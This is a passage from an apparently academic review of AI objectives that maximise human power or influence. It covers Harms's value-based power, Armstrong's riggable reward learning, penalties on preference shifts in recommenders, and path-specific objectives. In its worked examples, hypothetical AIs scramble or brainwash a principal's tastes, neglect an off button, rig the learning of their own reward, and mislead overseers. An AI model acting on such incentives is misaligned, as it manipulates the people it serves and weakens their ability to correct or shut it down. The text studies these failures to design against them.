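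Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that, when goals are mutually exclusive, high enough goal-based power guarantees that the person's actions carry at least a certain amount of information about what happens. The reverse does not hold, as the switchboard shows. They then ranked the states of 1,000 small, randomly generated environments by channel capacity, and again by this guaranteed minimum of information, which rises with goal-based power. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. These environments contained no useless switches, since every outcome was a goal, so the two measures can rank states differently even in environments that weren't designed to separate them.

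### The model of the person

Goal-based power, unlike channel capacity, depends on how the AI expects this particular person to act, including what they know, what they expect others to do and how often they make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham sketch a model in which the person sometimes follows habit, including social norms, and otherwise deliberates imperfectly, so they are more likely, but not certain, to choose a better action. Suppose someone has two buttons, one for each of two goals, and would press the right one 88% of the time. With $\zeta=2$ their power is about 0.63 bits, compared with one bit for someone who never makes a mistake. An AI could raise the score by labelling the buttons more clearly or teaching the person to use them. It would also avoid offering so many options that the person chooses badly. But because the score depends on what people expect others to do, it can also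 reward an AI for giving them false expectations about one another.

### Asking for confirmation

Because the model includes mistakes, the AI has a reason to check an order before carrying it out. In the example Heitzig and Potham work through, a person wants the AI to do either A or B and gives the wrong instruction with probability $\epsilon$ each time. The AI waits until the person has given the same instruction $k$ times in a row, counting the original order. If the instructions disagree, they start again. The person's capability for the thing they want is

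$$C=\frac{\gamma^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\right)}$$

The numerator covers the case where all $k$ instructions are right. The expression in the inner brackets is the chance that the instructions disagree and the person has to start over.

If the person makes a mistake one time in ten and $\gamma$ is 0.99, obeying at once gives a capability of 0.891. Asking for confirmation once raises it to 0.964. Asking twice lowers it slightly to 0.958, because the extra delay reduces capability more than the extra accuracy raises it. So the AI asks once and then obeys. This result is sensitive to details. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* got two confirmations from the same numbers because its formula did not discount the final, successful round. A higher error rate also does not always lead to more questions, since a very error-prone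 person will often fail to confirm a correct order.

An AI that maximizes channel capacity would have no reason to ask, since its measure ignores slips. This is an advantage of the goal-based measure, but that measure also gives the AI a less welcome reason to ask. The calculation assumes the AI is rewarded only for the person's present power. If the AI is also rewarded for their future power, it will ask more often before doing anything irreversible, because carrying out the order ends the person's ability to choose. It eventually obeys, since a person whose orders never take effect can't attain the goal, but the questions may annoy someone who made up their mind long ago.

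### Making commitments

The measure also gives the AI a reason to make promises. Suppose again that the person wants A or B. The AI could do A. It could offer two unlabelled buttons, one for each task. Or it could label the buttons and bind itself to do what the labels say.

If the AI does A, the person attains one of the two goals for certain and never the other, which gives zero bits. With unlabelled buttons, the person has to guess, so their capability for each goal is one half and the score is −1 bit when $\zeta=2$. With labelled buttons, a person who reads the labels correctly scores one bit. Channel capacity is the same for labelled and unlabelled buttons, because the button determines the outcome in both cases and the formula does not include whether the person knows which button does what.

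In this example, the labels give the AI a higher score than simply doing A only if the person would press the right button more than about 71% of the time, a threshold that depends on the exponent. If the person is less reliable, the AI scores higher by picking a task itself. An objective meant to leave decisions to people can therefore take a decision away from those who are bad at carrying out their own wishes.

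Heitzig and Potham also prove, more generally, that an AI never loses by committing at the outset to the policy it would have followed anyway, provided the person is perfectly rational and thinks the AI might do anything it has not ruled out. The AI usually gains, because the person can then plan around its policy. But few people could absorb a complete description of an AI's policy. An AI with a handful of buttons would have to group the possible goals and find, for each button, a policy that serves one group reasonably well.

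### Many people, over time

Yang and colleagues left open how much each person's power should count. Heitzig and Potham answer that question with further axioms. If $W_h$ is the power of person $h$, the power of everyone together is

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi W_h(s)}$$

The larger $\xi$ (xi) is, the more the formula protects the people with the least power. If $\xi$ is 1 and two people have one bit each, the AI can't make up for taking one person's last bit, however much power it gives the other. But if three people start with one bit each and the AI takes one person's bit while raising the other two to three bits, the total goes up. To prevent gains to a million others from making up for the loss of one person's last bit, $\xi$ would have to be about 20.

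The formula usually favours sharing resources equally, but not when each extra unit of resources gives a person more power than the last. In one example, power grows with the square of a person's share, so the AI gives everything to one of two people.

The AI calculates long-term power by combining these totals over future moments, giving less weight to distant ones. The formula also penalizes unevenness over time and uncertainty about which future will occur. The AI then maximizes the result softly, choosing each action with a probability proportional to $2^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the long-term power it expects after the action, in bits. If $\beta$ is 5, the AI is 32 times as likely to take an action as an alternative that scores one bit lower.

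Heitzig and Potham prefer a soft maximizer to one that always takes the best-scoring action because they expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, which a strict maximizer might sacrifice completely. But a soft maximizer gives every available action a nonzero probability, so if flipping a switch would destroy the world, it will flip that switch with some small probability.

Counting future possibilities can also lead the AI to oppose a person's decisions. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* gives the example of a pill that would put a person into a permanent coma. The pill gives the person one more option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. For someone who can otherwise attain about 100 goals, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 provides the pill only if their chance of taking it at any step is below about one in a million. Most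 people would be glad of that, but the formula gives the AI a similar reason to hinder someone who wants to take monastic vows.

### Toy models and one experiment

Nearly all the evidence for these behaviours comes from calculations in very small worlds, often with only one person, who is sometimes perfectly rational. Heitzig and Potham hypothesise other behaviours, such as following social norms, but do not analyse them formally.

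They also ran one experiment, in which a locked door on a grid separated a simulated person from a green square. The AI did not know that the person wanted the square, and every open cell was a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Like Du and colleagues' test with blocks, this supports the claim that an AI can help without knowing what someone wants. It is weaker evidence for counting goals instead of bits, because an assistant that just counted the cells the person could reach would probably have opened the door too. As in the earlier experiments, the AI could not have learned to change the person, because its model of the person stayed fixed while it learned its own policy.

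Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments. Most of all, they want thorough red-teaming, in which independent researchers try to make the whole system fail. One failure that worries them is wishful thinking, in which training produces a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, especially of how people behave. If an AI overestimated how well people understood its buttons, it would also overestimate their power and have no incentive to explain the buttons better. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues are similarly cautious, and do not claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself.

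## The case for measuring influence over fixed hypothetical values

Goal-based power rises when an AI replaces a lottery with a fixed result, even though the person decides nothing in either case. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a measure that scores both cases as zero because it counts only the difference people's own choices make. He withdrew it in 2025 after finding that it could reward an AI for making the world terrible by most people's standards. That flaw does not undermine his argument for keeping the AI's beliefs about the principal's values out of the score.

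Harms started from the intuition that someone has power over a thing when their values shape it through their actions. His first formula compared what happens when a person acts with what happens when they do nothing. He dropped it because of a case much like the lamp and the camera. Suppose an AI reads a woman's wishes from her body language and rearranges the world to suit her as soon as she does anything at all. Acting then gets her far more than doing nothing, so the formula assigns her a great deal of power, even though it makes no difference which action she takes.

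### Local power

His second formula compares a person's action with the one someone with different values would have taken in their place. He called the result local power because it applies to one environment and one set of values.

Call the person Alice and her environment $x$. A set of values $v$ gives each outcome $d$ a number between −100 and 100. Local power is

$$L(x,v)=\sum_{v'}Q(v')\sum_{d}v(d)\,\Big[\Pr(d\mid x,v',a_v)-\Pr(d\mid x,v',a_{v'})\Big]$$

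Here $Q$ is the reference distribution, $a_v$ is the action that Alice would take if she had values $v$, and $a_{v'}$ is the action she would take if she had values $v'$. One could estimate the result by repeating these steps many times and averaging:

1. Take Alice's environment and one set of values, $v$.
2. Draw a second set of values, $v'$, at random from $Q$.
3. Draw the action that Alice would take in this environment if she had values $v$.
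4. Draw the outcome of that action, but suppose that her values are $v'$ wherever they affect the outcome directly, for instance through her facial expression.
5. Score the outcome by $v$.
6. Go back to step 3, draw the action she would take if she had values $v'$ instead, and again score the outcome by $v$. Subtract this score from the first.

Step 4 deliberately gives Alice the order of a pizza lover and the face of a broccoli lover. Her face then carries no information about $v$, so the outcome can suit $v$ better than chance only if her action causes it to.

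Like Heitzig and Potham, Harms needs a model of how a person would behave given each thing they might want. He also assumes that no environment rules out any set of values completely. Even if someone has brainwashed Alice into hating broccoli, the model must predict what she would order if she loved it.

### Queen Alice's dinner

In Harms's main example, Alice is a queen whose servants bring her dinner. She values broccoli at −50, cake at 10 and pizza at 80. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. For the comparison, $Q$ assigns each food a random value, with every whole number from −100 to 100 equally likely.

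The servants are not very good at first. They bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza with probability

$$0.9\times0.7+0.05\times0.15+0.05\times0.15=0.645$$

and cake and broccoli with probability 0.1775 each. The expected value of her dinner is

$$0.645\times80+0.1775\times10+0.1775\times(-50)=44.5$$

The other half of the formula considers a person with values drawn from $Q$, who is equally likely to prefer any of the three foods, so each is equally likely to arrive. By Alice's standards, the average dinner is worth (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or about 13.3. Her local power is the difference between the two halves, about 31, or about 16% of the distance between the worst possible value and the best.

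If the servants always bring what she orders, the expected value rises to 70 and her local power to about 57. But if they read her body language perfectly and ignore her orders, her local power is zero, even though she gets pizza every night. In the formula, the servants respond to the body language of someone with values $v'$, and her order changes nothing.

| The servants | Alice's order | Order based on other values | Local power |
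|---|---|---|---|
| bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| read her body language and ignore her orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| never bring what she orders | −15 | 13.3 | −28.3 |

The last row, which I added to Harms's example, has the servants choose with equal probability between the two foods Alice did not order. Her local power is negative because ordering by her own tastes makes dinner worse than ordering by someone else's. Measured in bits, she would still have some influence here, as would a switch wired backwards. If Alice found out and began to order food she disliked, the model of her actions would change and her local power would rise again.

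The formula also detects some kinds of manipulation that channel-capacity empowerment misses. Suppose the servants are perfect but an AI pressures Alice so heavily that she orders pizza whatever her values are. The two actions in the formula are then always the same, so her local power is zero, while channel capacity stays at log₂ 3 bits. If the pressure works only half the time, her local power falls by half, to about 28, but the expected value of her dinners rises from 70 to 75 because the pressure overrides some of the slips in which she orders the wrong food. An AI would therefore apply the pressure if it were rewarded for her satisfaction, but not if it were rewarded for her local power.

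Asking for confirmation would handle the slips better, as it does for goal-based power. If the servants wait until she gives the same order twice in a row, and her slips are independent, her local power rises from about 57 to about 66. Harms expected this kind of behaviour in general. An AI can raise the score by strengthening the link from a person's values to their actions, for instance by giving them a way to put what they want into words.

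Every set of values has the same upper and lower limits, so that sets with larger numbers don't dominate any average. Heitzig and Potham avoid this problem by using capabilities, which can't exceed 1. But Harms does not stretch each set of values to fill the whole range, because people also care about things other than dinner. If Alice put broccoli at −5, cake at 1 and pizza at 8, control over the menu would give her only a tenth as much local power.

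### Power and power gain

Local power still requires someone to specify what Alice values. To remove that requirement, Harms averages over the reference distribution:

$$\text{Power}(x)=\sum_{v}Q(v)\,L(x,v)$$

Both sets of values are now hypothetical, so the queen's real tastes no longer enter the calculation. The first set supplies one action and the standard for judging the outcomes, and the second supplies the other action. Her power is about 23 with the unreliable servants and about 43 with perfect ones. If she also stopped making slips, it would reach about 50, the maximum for a choice of three foods under this $Q$.

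The same calculation applies to the eight outcomes in the discussion of goal-based power. If $Q$ again draws the value of each outcome at random, a person who chooses the outcome without error has a power of about 78. Power is zero if the outcome is either always the same or purely random. So an AI that maximizes value-based power gains nothing by replacing a lottery with a fixed result, unless knowing the result helps the person decide something else.

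An AI chooses a policy, and the same policy can lead to many environments. Harms therefore averages power over the environments that a policy $\pi$ might produce, and subtracts the average under the null policy $\pi_0$. He called this empowerment, but *power gain* avoids confusion with the measures in bits:

$$G(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Power}(x)\mid\pi\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Power}(x)\mid\pi_0\big]$$

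If Alice has the unreliable servants and an AI trains them until they make no mistakes, the power gain is about 19. If the training works only half the time and otherwise does nothing, the gain is about 10. If the AI dismisses them and serves dinner according to her body language, it is about −23. Subtracting the null policy's score does not by itself affect which policy scores highest, because it changes every score by the same amount.

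The order of the averages also matters. Harms holds the environment fixed while he varies the values. To explain why, he imagines an AI that picks a random number and uses it to decide both what to bring about and what the person will want. Someone who knew only that Alice wanted pizza could infer that the AI had picked pizza, and conclude that she would get what she wanted. The same would hold for cake and broccoli, so she would seem well served whatever her tastes. When the environment is fixed, so is the AI's number, and supposing that Alice has different tastes does not change what the AI brings about.

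### Why the values must not come from the AI's beliefs

Harms found that replacing $Q$ with the AI's own estimate of what Alice values, given her environment, would reward the AI for changing her. The replacement might seem more natural because the score would then concern preferences she is likely to have, rather than ones she almost certainly lacks.

A simpler version of the kitchen example shows why. Suppose Alice has one of three possible sets of values, each with a different favourite food. She values her favourite at 80 and each of the other two at −20, she always orders her favourite, and the servants always bring it. The AI assigns the three possibilities probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and draws both sets of values in the formula from this distribution.

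If the two draws have the same favourite, the two orders are identical and contribute nothing. If the favourites differ, one order gets a dinner worth 80 and the other gets a dinner worth −20, so the difference is 100. Therefore

$$\text{Power}=100\,\big(1-p_1^2-p_2^2-p_3^2\big)$$

The expression in brackets is the probability that two independent draws differ. The more predictable Alice's tastes are, the lower it is.

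| Probability of each favourite | Power, using the AI's beliefs | Power, using a fixed $Q$ with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 66.7 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 18.5 | 66.7 |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 56 | 66.7 |
| one third each | 66.7 | 66.7 |

The first row is absurd because Alice controls the kitchen completely, yet her power is zero because the AI knows what she likes. Harms called this a fatalistic way of looking at choice. Once the AI is certain of her values, the formula compares her order with the order of someone identical to her, so her order counts as making no difference.

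The other rows show why an AI rewarded for Alice's power would choose to scramble her tastes over training her servants. Suppose Alice is 90% likely to love pizza, and the servants bring the right food only 70% of the time, which multiplies every score by 0.55. Her power is then about 10. Training the servants to bring the right food every time would raise it to 18.5. Scrambling her tastes so that each food is equally likely to be her favourite would raise it to about 37, even though the servants would still be right only 70% of the time.

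Adding randomness is not always the best way to raise the score. If some of Alice's tastes conflict more than others, the AI may do better to split the probability between the two that conflict most. If the servants never bring what she orders, her power is negative, so the AI gains by making her tastes completely predictable. In each of these cases, the score depends on how likely Alice is to have particular values, which gives the AI a reason to change those values.

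Fixing $Q$ in advance removes this reason. Power then depends only on $Q$, what Alice would do given each set of values, and what would happen next. It doesn't depend on how likely she is to actually have any particular values. Two environments that differ only in what Alice is likely to want therefore have the same score, as the last column of the table shows. The AI with bad servants would now train them, because that raises Alice's power from about 37 to about 67 and scrambling her tastes doesn't change it.

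Harms wanted a distribution $Q$ that gives simpler sets of values more weight, because there are usually infinitely many possible sets and a uniform distribution can't cover them all. He considered the choice somewhat arbitrary, since the designer removes the incentive to manipulate the principal's preferences by settling $Q$ beforehand.

The choice of $Q$ still affects how the AI behaves. Suppose the kitchen runs out of broccoli, and anyone who orders it gets cake. If $Q$ gives the three favourites equal weight, restocking broccoli raises Alice's power by about 33. If $Q$ gives pizza 90% of the weight and the other two favourites 5% each, restocking raises it by only 5. These numbers are the same whether or not the real Alice loves broccoli. The AI may therefore put little effort into protecting the options that a principal with unusual tastes cares about, and no evidence about those tastes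 will change the weights.

### Rigging what one is supposed to learn

The problem with using the AI's beliefs is one case of a more general problem. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn what they should be maximizing while they are already maximizing it. Its example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which career to value. A banker's reward is 10 and a doctor's is 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", asking teaches the child nothing, and the child picks the easier career by choosing which parent to ask.

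Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*, meaning that the agent's choice of policy can change which reward function it should expect to end up with. They show that an agent with a riggable process may choose an action that is sure to lose reward under every reward function it is considering. For example, suppose the child would normally ask the father and has to give up 2 units of reward to ask the mother instead. Giving up those units leaves a banker with 8 instead of 10 and a doctor with −1 instead of 1, so it is worse under either reward function. The child still asks the mother, because that leads to 8 as a banker, while asking the father leads to 1 as a doctor.

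Making a process unriggable is not always enough. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to be rewarded if its side loses instead. The chance that it ends up rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so it has not rigged anything on average. But it will choose to be rewarded for losing, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

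In a variant of the kitchen example, Alice has had one of three equally likely upbringings, each of which would give her a different favourite food with certainty. Someone who didn't know her upbringing would give each food a probability of one third. But Harms calculates power separately for each environment, and in each one her favourite is certain, so her power by the AI's beliefs is zero. If the AI scrambles her tastes, each food still has an overall probability of one third, but her power rises to 66.7. A rule that only prevented the AI from shifting her average tastes would not stop this.

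The stronger condition is that a learning process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but can't alter. If both parents would give the same answer, the child who asks one of them only learns what it is. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse also holds, in terms of expected rewards, if the set of possible environments is large enough. They also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using counterfactuals.

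A fixed $Q$ meets the stronger condition in the simplest way, since it does not depend on the environment, but it also never improves. An agent with an uninfluenceable learning process can still learn what a person values and adjust its objective accordingly. With a fixed $Q$, what the AI learns about Alice may help it predict her, but it never gives her real wishes more weight in the score. Those wishes affect the result only when she acts on them, as supporters of influence objectives intend.

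### An AI that already knows what you want

A second benefit of fixing $Q$ is that the AI still has a reason to obey even when it thinks it knows what the principal will say. Harms discussed this for an AI with an off button. The AI acts, the principal either presses the button or doesn't, and the AI acts again.

Suppose Alice wants the AI either off or running. She values the outcome she wants at 100 and the other at −100, and she presses the button if and only if she wants the AI off. Let $Q$ give the two possibilities equal weight. If the AI turns itself off at once or disables the button, nothing Alice does afterwards matters, so her power is zero. If it waits and does what she indicates, her power is 200 × ½, or 100. So even if the AI is already sure that Alice wants it off, it keeps the button working, waits, and shuts down when she presses it.

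Now suppose the AI uses its own beliefs and is 99% sure that she wants it off. Waiting is worth only

$$200\,\big(1-0.99^2-0.01^2\big)\approx4$$

and the value shrinks towards zero as the AI becomes more certain. If keeping the button in working order took even a little away from Alice's power elsewhere, the AI could score higher by neglecting it. This is dangerous because an AI can be certain and wrong. With a fixed $Q$, its confidence has no effect on the reward for listening.

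The benefit comes with a drawback, since a principal who obviously wants the AI off still has to say so. Harms also pointed out that his example left out an essential part of the problem, because the AI did no useful work before the principal gave an order.

### From a formula to training

Harms supported the measure with worked examples, not experiments. Even before he withdrew it, he advised against making it central to training a powerful AI. He considered it incomplete and impossible to compute at a realistic scale. He also trusted people to recognize bad behaviour in a concrete case more than he trusted any equation. He thought developers would probably do better to train an AI on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour.

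Potham and Harms nevertheless proposed using a formal measure of corrigibility in training in 2025, before the withdrawal, citing Harms's earlier work for the measure. They suggested rewarding AI agents for maximizing it while interacting with simulated principals, then training language models on the successful runs. The other methods they proposed included fine-tuning on examples and learning from human feedback.

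Simulated principals would make value-based power easier to calculate, because a developer can give a simulated person any values and observe what they do. Since nobody can do this with a real person, the AI would have to predict what its principal would do with values the principal has never had, and an error in that prediction could make a powerless person appear powerful. If the AI wrongly believed that Alice's orders reflected her tastes, for example, it would see no need to find out why she kept ordering pizza.

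### No reason to avoid brainwashing

Fixing $Q$ stops an AI from gaining by changing the principal's values when nothing else changes. But Harms acknowledged that it gives the AI no reason to leave those values alone. If reshaping them completely would increase the principal's power in some other way, an AI that maximizes power gain will do it.

Suppose the servants are perfect and a hypnotist can cure Alice of ordering the wrong food, which raises her power from about 43 to about 50. The treatment also leaves her with a passion for broccoli. A speech therapist could cure her equally well without affecting her tastes. Both treatments give the same power gain, so the AI is indifferent between them, and it would choose the hypnotist if hypnosis were even slightly more reliable. Harms regarded this as a serious defect and tried to correct it by multiplying power gain by a measure of how close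 the principal's values stay to what they would have been under the null policy.

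## The case for penalizing or ignoring the AI's effect on preferences

The hypnotist example shows why an influence objective may need a separate safeguard for the principal's preferences. Researchers have proposed either penalizing the AI for the preference shifts it causes or calculating its score as though it had caused none.

### A price for changing values

Harms chose the first design. His final score multiplies power gain by a similarity:

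$$G(\pi)\times\text{sim}\big(P(V\mid\pi),\,P(V\mid\pi_0)\big)$$

Here $P(V\mid\pi)$ gives the probability of each set of values the principal might actually have if the AI follows policy $\pi$, and $P(V\mid\pi_0)$ gives the same under the null policy. The similarity is 1 when the two distributions are identical and approaches 0 as they cease to overlap. Harms suggested the function

$$\text{sim}=e^{-D},\qquad D=\sum_v P(v\mid\pi)\,\ln\frac{P(v\mid\pi)}{P(v\mid\pi_0)}$$

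$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Suppose that under the null policy Alice would be equally likely to want to keep her palace or to sell it. Under the AI's policy, she is 90% likely to want to keep it. Then

$$D=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx0.37$$

and the similarity is about 0.69. The AI still does better by shifting her values if this raises its power gain by more than about 45%. If the best policy that leaves her values alone has a power gain of 20, and one that shifts them has a power gain of 30, the second wins by 20.8 to 20.

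So the penalty discourages changing someone's values but does not forbid it. A designer could make the penalty stronger. With the tenth power of the similarity, for example, the same shift would have to come with about 40 times the power gain. But a stronger penalty also discourages harmless influence. Harms noted that even his version discourages an AI from talking to its principal about the history of philosophy, because doing so might change what the principal values.

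If the AI makes it almost certain that the principal has one particular set of values, the similarity falls to roughly the probability that they would have had those values anyway. If Alice had a 5% chance of loving broccoli best, the hypnotist who gives her a passion for it would have to offer 20 times the speech therapist's power gain for the AI to choose him. The AI would therefore choose the therapist, which is what Harms wanted. Unsettling Alice's preferences also requires a larger power gain than settling them. Moving her from 50/50 to 90/10 requires 45% more power gain, while moving her from 90/10 to 50/50 requires 67% more.

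Harms used a product because he saw no obvious way to convert a change in values into units of power. The product makes the penalty for shifting the principal's values a percentage of the AI's whole power gain. The penalty is therefore large for an AI that already does a great deal for its principal and almost zero for one that does very little.

The penalty also doesn't apply to changes that cancel out on average, because it compares overall probabilities. In the earlier example of Alice's three possible upbringings, the similarity stays at 1 even if the AI scrambles her tastes.

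### Penalties in a simulated recommender system

Before Harms proposed his penalty, other researchers had tried a similar idea on recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement can increase it by shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that designers predict such shifts before deploying a system and train it to avoid those they have no reason to trust.

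Carroll and colleagues used simulated users and deliberately designed the simulation to reward manipulation. Each user's preference was a direction, like a compass bearing, and started near 130 degrees. Users made more predictable choices when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences toward those directions. Users also tended to adopt preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy.

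They first trained a neural network on 7,500 records of ten interactions each. It learned to infer users' changing preferences from what they had seen and chosen, and could then simulate how those preferences would develop under a different recommender. The penalized recommender's reward was the sum of three equally weighted scores. Each score measured the value of the items users chose according to a different set of preferences: their current ones, their initial ones, or the ones they would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random.

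The table gives the results when the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users.

| Preferences used to value the items | Long-term, no penalty | Long-term, with penalty | Short-term, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.71 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 | 1.99 |
| With a random recommender | −1.09 | 4.57 | 2.01 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 | 9.69 |

Without the penalty, users ended up engaging with items that were worth nothing by their original standards. The penalty corrected this, but engagement fell by 30%, which is more than the "slight" drop that Carroll and colleagues describe. The sum more than doubled, but the penalized recommender was trained to maximize it, so the increase is weak evidence that the sum measures the right thing.

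The method also worked when the recommenders trained only on the neural network's imitation of the users, as they would have to in practice. When tested on the original simulated users, the penalized recommender had a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36. The network's estimate for the unpenalized one was 7.17, so a designer who relied on the estimates would have ranked the two correctly but missed much of the damage.

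This is early evidence from a narrow setting. The recommender had only six mixtures of content to choose from, while an AI that holds conversations has many more ways to change someone's mind. The experiment also rewarded the recommender for engagement rather than influence. And with real people, there is no true record of preferences to check the estimates against.

### Scoring the AI as if it had changed nothing

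The second design aims to make changing the principal's preferences useless to the AI, which requires a way to tell which changes are useful. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses a causal influence diagram, whose arrows show how an agent's decision affects other things and how these affect its score. The agent can have a control incentive on something only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision to that thing and on to the score.

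In one example, a lecturer who wants good test results decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer can have a control incentive on attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects the results. The lecturer has no control incentive on student illness, which affects the results but is outside the lecturer's control. The test for a control incentive on attendance is to keep the lecturer's best decision but suppose that attendance is what it would have been under the other decision. The incentive exists if this changes the expected results for every best policy the lecturer could follow. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an *instrumental control incentive*, because control is a means of raising the score, and applies the test to a recommender that can influence users' opinions.

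For an AI that maximizes effective empowerment, a chain of arrows runs from its policy through the principal's preferences and actions to its score. Harms's fixed $Q$ breaks that chain, at least if the principal acts only once. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a way to break it for other objectives too. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say which state of it would be good and if deliberate interference could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. The AI then evaluates its actions as follows:

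1. The designer decides which parts of the world are delicate, such as the principal's preferences, and chooses a default action or policy for the AI.
2. The AI predicts how the delicate parts would develop under the default.
3. For each action it is considering, the AI predicts how everything else would develop, but supposes that the delicate parts follow their default course.
4. It calculates its score in this partly imaginary future, and takes the action with the highest score.

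In symbols, the AI maximizes the average of

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

where $a$ is the action under consideration, $\pi$ is the policy the AI expects to follow afterwards, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course the delicate parts would take under the default action $\bar a$. The result is a *path-specific objective*, because it counts only the effects that reach the score along approved paths.

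A reader of Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gave a numerical example. A website suggests five posts in a row, and the visitor leaves as soon as one fails to interest them. Visitors click on a post about cats half the time. They click on a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but those who click become so fond of pandas that they click on every panda post after it. Five panda posts get two clicks on average, and five cat posts get about 0.97, so an AI that maximizes clicks shows pandas. An AI with a path-specific objective instead calculates clicks as if the visitor's interest in pandas never changed. This gives about 0.66 clicks for pandas, so it shows cats.

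Farquhar and colleagues also tested the idea in a small simulated world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but someone is standing in it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them, but when the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent plans as if they would stay on the path even if pushed. The short way then looks worthless, so it takes the long one. If the person has already fallen in by accident, the agent takes the short way because it still responds to their actual position, and nothing in its objective gives it a reason to help them out of the river.

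The palace kitchen example shows the difference between the two designs. It uses the version of power based on the AI's beliefs about Alice, where she is 90% likely to love pizza and the servants bring the right food 70% of the time. The table shows the gain from training the servants to always bring the right food, from scrambling her tastes so that each food is equally likely to be her favourite, and from doing both. The similarity after scrambling is about 0.39.

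| What the AI does | Power gain | Multiplied by the similarity | With tastes on their default course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the servants | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Scrambles her tastes | 26.5 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Does both | 56.5 | 22.2 | 8.3 |

With the penalty, the AI still scrambles her tastes, because the extra power adds more to its reward than the penalty subtracts. With a path-specific objective, the AI gets the same reward for training the servants whether or not it scrambles her tastes, so it has no reason either to scramble them or to avoid doing so.

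Path-specific objectives are also hard to calculate. Beyond a single step, nobody can measure the required effects by experiment, because they combine events from two incompatible histories. The AI has to rely on a simulation or on assumptions about how people would have behaved. The designer also has to draw a correct causal diagram and find a way to observe people's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical question, and so is choosing the default course.

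*MONA* (2025) removes some of the same incentives more simply. It trains an agent to maximize only the reward for its current step, which includes approval from an overseer who considers the longer term. The paper uses the same test on a causal diagram to prove that the agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas ordinary training creates control incentives on all of them. The agent therefore gains nothing by gradually changing someone's preferences over many steps. But it still has a control incentive on its current approval, so it could gain by misleading the overseer within a single step.

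### Protecting what the AI learns

Armstrong and colleagues used a similar counterfactual to protect the process by which an AI learns its objective. An AI told to maximize whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now can rig the result by writing one itself. If it is instead told to maximize the reward function that would have been there if nobody had switched it on, writing its own doesn't change its objective, so the learning process is uninfluenceable.

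An experiment tested this on a grid, using the example of the child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Money lay one step north and a stethoscope one step south, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The mother's answer counted as the correct one. When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking either. Without an answer, it weighted both careers equally, so it took the money, for a reward of 4.9 by its own standard but −0.1 by the correct one. The counterfactual agent went straight for the stethoscope and got 0.9. When each parent's answer was an independent coin toss, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer, and averaged 2.45 by the correct standard, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

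Farquhar and colleagues class this method as a special case of their own, in which the delicate thing is the reward function. They add that this special case assumes the delicate thing does not directly affect the rest of the world. A principal's preferences violate that assumption because they affect everything the principal does, though it may be reasonable for a reward function stored in a computer.

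The method also fits poorly with corrigibility. Armstrong and colleagues admit that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make it unriggable, designers must therefore settle a great deal in advance, and a principal who later notices a mistake may have no way to correct it.

### Influence as a side effect

The main objection to removing the incentive is that an AI with no reason to change someone's preferences can still change them. If every post on a website makes people angrier, its readers will get angrier whichever posts the AI shows them.

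Armstrong and Gorman argue that the problem isn't limited to accidents of this kind. They describe a mobile game in which an AI picks each new player's first opponent, with the goal of getting the player to spend money. It can pick a stronger opponent with a plain longsword, or an equally strong one with the Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword Of Doom, which is no better than the longsword but much flashier and more expensive. A player who loses to the second opponent blames the sword and buys one.

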